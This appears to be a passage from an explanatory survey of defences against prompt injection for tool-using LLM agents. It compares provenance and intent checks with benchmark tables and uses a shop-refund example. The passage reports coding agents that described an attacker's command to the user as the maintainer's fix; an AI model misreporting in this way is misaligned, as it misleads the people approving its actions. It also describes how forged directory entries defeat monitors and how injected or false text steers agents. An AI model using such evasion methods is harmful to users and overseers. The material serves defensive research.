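| Check | Harmless calls blocked (of 9) | Attacks allowed (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 |
| FIDES-style | 3 | 5 |
| CaMeL-style | 6 | 0 |
| PACT | 0 | 0 |

FIDES is another system that labels data by trust. The researchers wrote their own versions of FIDES and CaMeL, and both versions evaluate each call as a whole. This may be unfair to CaMeL, because its actual policies receive separate tags for each argument and can check the recipient alone, as in the reminder to Bob.

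In related controlled tests, PACT completed only 40% of the harmless tasks when the researchers removed the roles. When they stopped it from carrying origins from one step to the next, it blocked 80% of attacks instead of all of them.

The second test used AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. This time, software had to work out the roles and sources. The table shows the share of user tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking.

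| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

PACT completed 7 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL, but up to 15 points fewer than an agent with no defence. The test gives much less information about security, because only one to three of the 27 attacks succeeded even without a defence. CaMeL stopped every attack, as did PACT with the last three models in the table. For the other two models, the paper reports that PACT stopped both 96.3% and 100% of attacks, a difference of one attack.

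### A trusted address that the user never meant

A value from a trusted source can also name the wrong person. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a user who asks an agent to send a quarterly summary to "my manager". The user means manager@company.com, but the agent picks legal-team@company.com from the company directory. Nobody has injected anything, and a provenance check accepts the address because the directory is a trusted source. Outdated directories, old email threads and documents planted by an insider can all cause this mistake.

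The paper's system, IntentFlow, compares the value itself with the request.

1. A model reads the request and writes an "intent contract" that lists the action and the expected recipients, files, dates and so on.
2. A directory maintained by hand converts phrases such as "my manager" into addresses.
3. The agent proposes a call, and IntentFlow traces each argument to its source.
4. IntentFlow checks each argument against both the contract and the rules on sources.
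5. If every argument passes, IntentFlow hashes the call. It compares the hash again just before the tool runs, in case something has changed.

For an argument with value v, the test in step 4 is

Safe(v) = IntentAuthorizes(v) ∧ ProvenanceAllowed(v)

The first condition requires a recipient or other authority-bearing value to match the contract or appear in the request. Body text and other content may come from documents.

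To measure what the first condition adds, the researchers wrote 50 legitimate tasks and 50 attacks in which every wrong value came from trusted internal material.

| Check | Wrong calls allowed (of 50) | Legitimate tasks blocked (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance only | 50 | 0 |
| Progent-style | 39 | 4 |
| Intent only | 2 | 0 |
| CaMeL-style | 0 | 16 |
| IntentFlow | 0 | 0 |

Here, the CaMeL-style check accepts a value only if the request contains it word for word, so it rejects people and services that the user refers to by another name. IntentFlow avoids this because its directory includes those other names. The two wrong calls that passed the intent-only check came from errors in the supplied contracts.

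In a broader set of 200 attacks, checking provenance alone let 101 wrong calls through, while IntentFlow let 24 through. All 24 changed content, such as an email's subject or a file's text. None of the 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments succeeded against IntentFlow. In a separate trial, GPT-4o-mini acted as the agent and proposed a corrupted call in 17 of 110 attacked tasks. IntentFlow blocked all 17.

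These figures depend on the researchers having supplied correct contracts, declared the role of every argument, and marked which documents contained injections. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the contracts for 400 of the tasks, no decision changed, but the researchers acknowledge that those tasks hardly test contract writing. The prototype also accepts any value that appears in the request, including a fragment of an address, even if an injected document contains it too.

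Roles are harder to infer. In the test on 150 arguments from outside connectors, the software missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones and had a macro F1 score of 72%. (F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its labels that are correct, and macro F1 averages this over the categories.) The attack results above don't include the effect of such misses.

IntentFlow also has trouble when a request doesn't identify its target clearly. In a test with service addresses that were hard to resolve, it carried out only 14 of 30 legitimate requests. A version that asked the user about unclear cases carried out 28, but the simulated user always answered correctly. The clerk's request, "Refund the broken kettle", has the same problem because it contains no order number for IntentFlow to compare.

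### When attackers can write to the trusted source

All these systems rely on labels that mark which sources to trust, but a tool's output may mix several sources. *PIPES* (2026) gives the example of a browser tool that returns an article, its advertisements and its readers' comments as one block of text. The IntentFlow evaluation tested a similar problem with 40 attacks in which a trusted document contained a passage from outside. A provenance check that labelled each document as a whole allowed all 40 wrong calls. IntentFlow without its checks on database queries allowed 11, all harmful queries, and the full version allowed none.

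An attacker may also be able to add something that looks like a trusted record. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this on recorded AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o. They checked the recordings with monitoring software and did not run the agent again. Their rule for banking flags a transfer to payee p if

transfer(p) ∧ ¬ known(p)

where known(p) means that p appeared earlier in the run as a sender or recipient in account data. A similar rule for office work flags an email to anyone who hasn't appeared in a directory or contact field.

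| | Banking | Office work |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks flagged | 403 of 576 (70.0%) | 203 of 518 (39.2%) |
| Harmless runs flagged | 6 of 25 (24.0%) | 5 of 46 (10.9%) |
| Flags removed by a false entry | 94.0% | 99.0% |
| Flags removed by a false entry, with the stricter rule | 0% | 0% |

For the third row, the researchers added to each flagged run one false entry that looked like a directory record. The monitor then treated the attacker's account or address as known and withdrew almost all its flags. It accepted the entry because of its format, without establishing who wrote it.

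The stricter rule accepts a payee only from the result of a lookup the agent actually made. It flagged the same numbers of attacks and harmless runs as the simple rule, so a test without false entries would have shown no difference. The stricter rule would still fail if the attacker could edit the record the lookup returns.

A source that attackers can write to cannot serve as an authority, however official its contents look. The shop therefore needs to know who can edit each field. If suppliers can update their own entries in the shop's directory, an entry may be good evidence of a supplier's telephone number, but the shop shouldn't redirect a payment because of it without another check.

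The agent's own conversation is writable in this sense too, so Fei and colleagues gave Progent only the user's original messages. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, a monitor that likewise derives permissions only from the user's submitted task, because models tend to repeat targets they have read.

People can make the same mistake as the software. In tests of coding agents by Choi and colleagues, forged origin details made an attacker's comment look as if the project's maintainer had written it. The agents asked the user to approve the resulting command but described it as the maintainer's fix. A user who relied on that description would probably have approved the command.

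### Where a value came from and why the model chose it

Suppose the clerk's search returns orders 4417 and 4471, and a customer's email falsely says the kettle in 4471 was the broken one. The model copies 4471 from the search result. The number has a clear and trustworthy origin in the shop's records, but the email determined which number the model copied.

To detect this, the host has to track influence as well as text. CaMeL has a strict mode that does so, as *PolicySniff* (2026) describes. Consider a program with this step:

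if the page is in English, then recipient := Alice, else recipient := Bob

If the user supplied both names, an ordinary tracker labels the recipient as coming from the user. Strict mode also adds the label of the condition:

labels(recipient) = labels(chosen name) ∪ labels(page)

The recipient now counts as untrusted, because the page's content determined which name was chosen. That label is right if the page's author has tricked the agent. But the user may have asked for this, with Alice handling English pages and Bob handling the rest. A policy that blocks every untrusted recipient would then block a legitimate email unless the user confirmed it or someone wrote an exception.

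*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) measures how often influence gives a false alarm. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and a banking tool supplies Alice's account number. The transfer can't happen without that number, so the tool strongly influences the call, but the user chose the payee.

Researchers studied a score calculated by removing each source from the context in turn to see how much it supports the proposed action. An action looks more like an attack when outside text supports it more than the user's request does. The researchers built 24 pairs of cases with identical actions and permissions, where the user stated the required value in one case and a legitimate tool supplied it in the other. With either of two scoring models, the case with the tool-supplied value looked more like an attack in all 24 pairs.

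The score contains some information about attacks, since unauthorized actions scored worse overall. But on average, moving a value from the user to a tool changed the score more than replacing an authorized action with an unauthorized one. With the threshold set to flag no authorized actions, one scoring model caught 12 of 48 unauthorized actions and the other caught 18.

The researchers found a similar problem with AttriGuard. When they submitted fixed calls, it blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AttriGuard did better with a live agent. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorized result occurred in 2 of 70 runs with AttriGuard and 17 of 70 without it. Influence can therefore be useful evidence, but it doesn't establish whether the user gave permission.

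Some tasks require an agent to make a choice based on material that interested parties wrote. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested coding agents that had to install one of two software packages. One package's publisher falsely wrote in its description that the other was no longer being developed. The description contained no instruction, and the publisher was entitled to list the package. Claude Opus 5 chose that publisher's package in 43 of 72 trials, while GPT-5.5 never did.

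A rule about where the package name comes from can't solve this. If the name must come from the user, the agent can't do the task, because the user asked for a suitable package without naming one. If the name may come from the catalogue, the rule allows both packages. Telling the agent who had written each description didn't stop any of the 72 attacks in that test.

Louck and colleagues instead check a publisher's "standing", meaning whether it is entitled to make a claim about a particular package. Publishers may describe their own packages but not a competitor's, unless the catalogue's operator has given them that role. Software can check this without determining whether the claim is true. Removing claims that failed the check stopped 130 of 131 previously successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. However, a language model has to find the claims in the text, and the rule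 allows publishers to lie about their own packages.

The shop could use a similar rule for refunds and count a customer's email as evidence only about that customer's orders. An email from the buyer of order 4417 then couldn't justify a refund on order 4471, though the rule would not help the shop determine whether the kettle was broken.

### The work of labelling fields and allowing exceptions

The protection can fail if these roles and sources are assigned incorrectly. On 20 real MCP tools, PACT's software assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right source 77.4% of the time. It first looks for exact matches with earlier text, which works well for an account number but less well when the model has reworded something. *AGATE* (2026) also found that rewritten arguments and reused legitimate content caused problems for checks that compare text.

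Consistent labelling mistakes do more damage than random ones. When the researchers mislabelled half of PACT's roles at random, it still blocked 88% of attacks, with some help from other policies. When they labelled every target as content, it blocked only 40%. A company that misunderstands one common field, such as `path`, could repeat the error in every tool that uses it.

Labelling by hand is practical for a small set of tools. In a week-long trial of PACT with 15 tools, setting up the roles took 75 minutes. PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 harmless calls, and its checks took well under a millisecond. A company with hundreds of outside tools would have much more labelling to do, and would have to review the labels whenever a tool changed. *PIPES* suggests labelling the fields of a tool's output once, but this works only if those fields are stable and narrow.

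AuthGraph, by Wang and colleagues, tries to reduce this work by having a model derive the permitted sources from the user's request and the list of tools before it sees any outside text. With GPT-4o, this reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 40% to 1%. Agents still completed 76% of ordinary tasks, compared with 79% without a defence and 53% with CaMeL. But a permitted source can still supply a value that the user didn't mean, as the company directory did.

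*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) learns the normal sources of each argument from an agent's past runs. It treats the user's contacts as trusted and incoming email as untrusted, and uses a language model to judge unclear cases. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it blocked 94.3% of injections that would have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. However, the agent itself reports where its values came from, and the researchers exclude ambiguous requests such as "pay the bill" when there are several bills.

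Exceptions need as much care as labels. Willison worries about asking ordinary users to think about security policies, and that users who see too many approval requests will agree to everything. If the shop makes too few exceptions, clerks will have to approve every refund whose account comes from the payment records. If it makes a broad exception, such as accepting any account from an internal system, it will also accept a forged account in the address book. An exception limited to one field, like the typed releases that Santos-Grueiro uses, would accept only the account that paid for the order.
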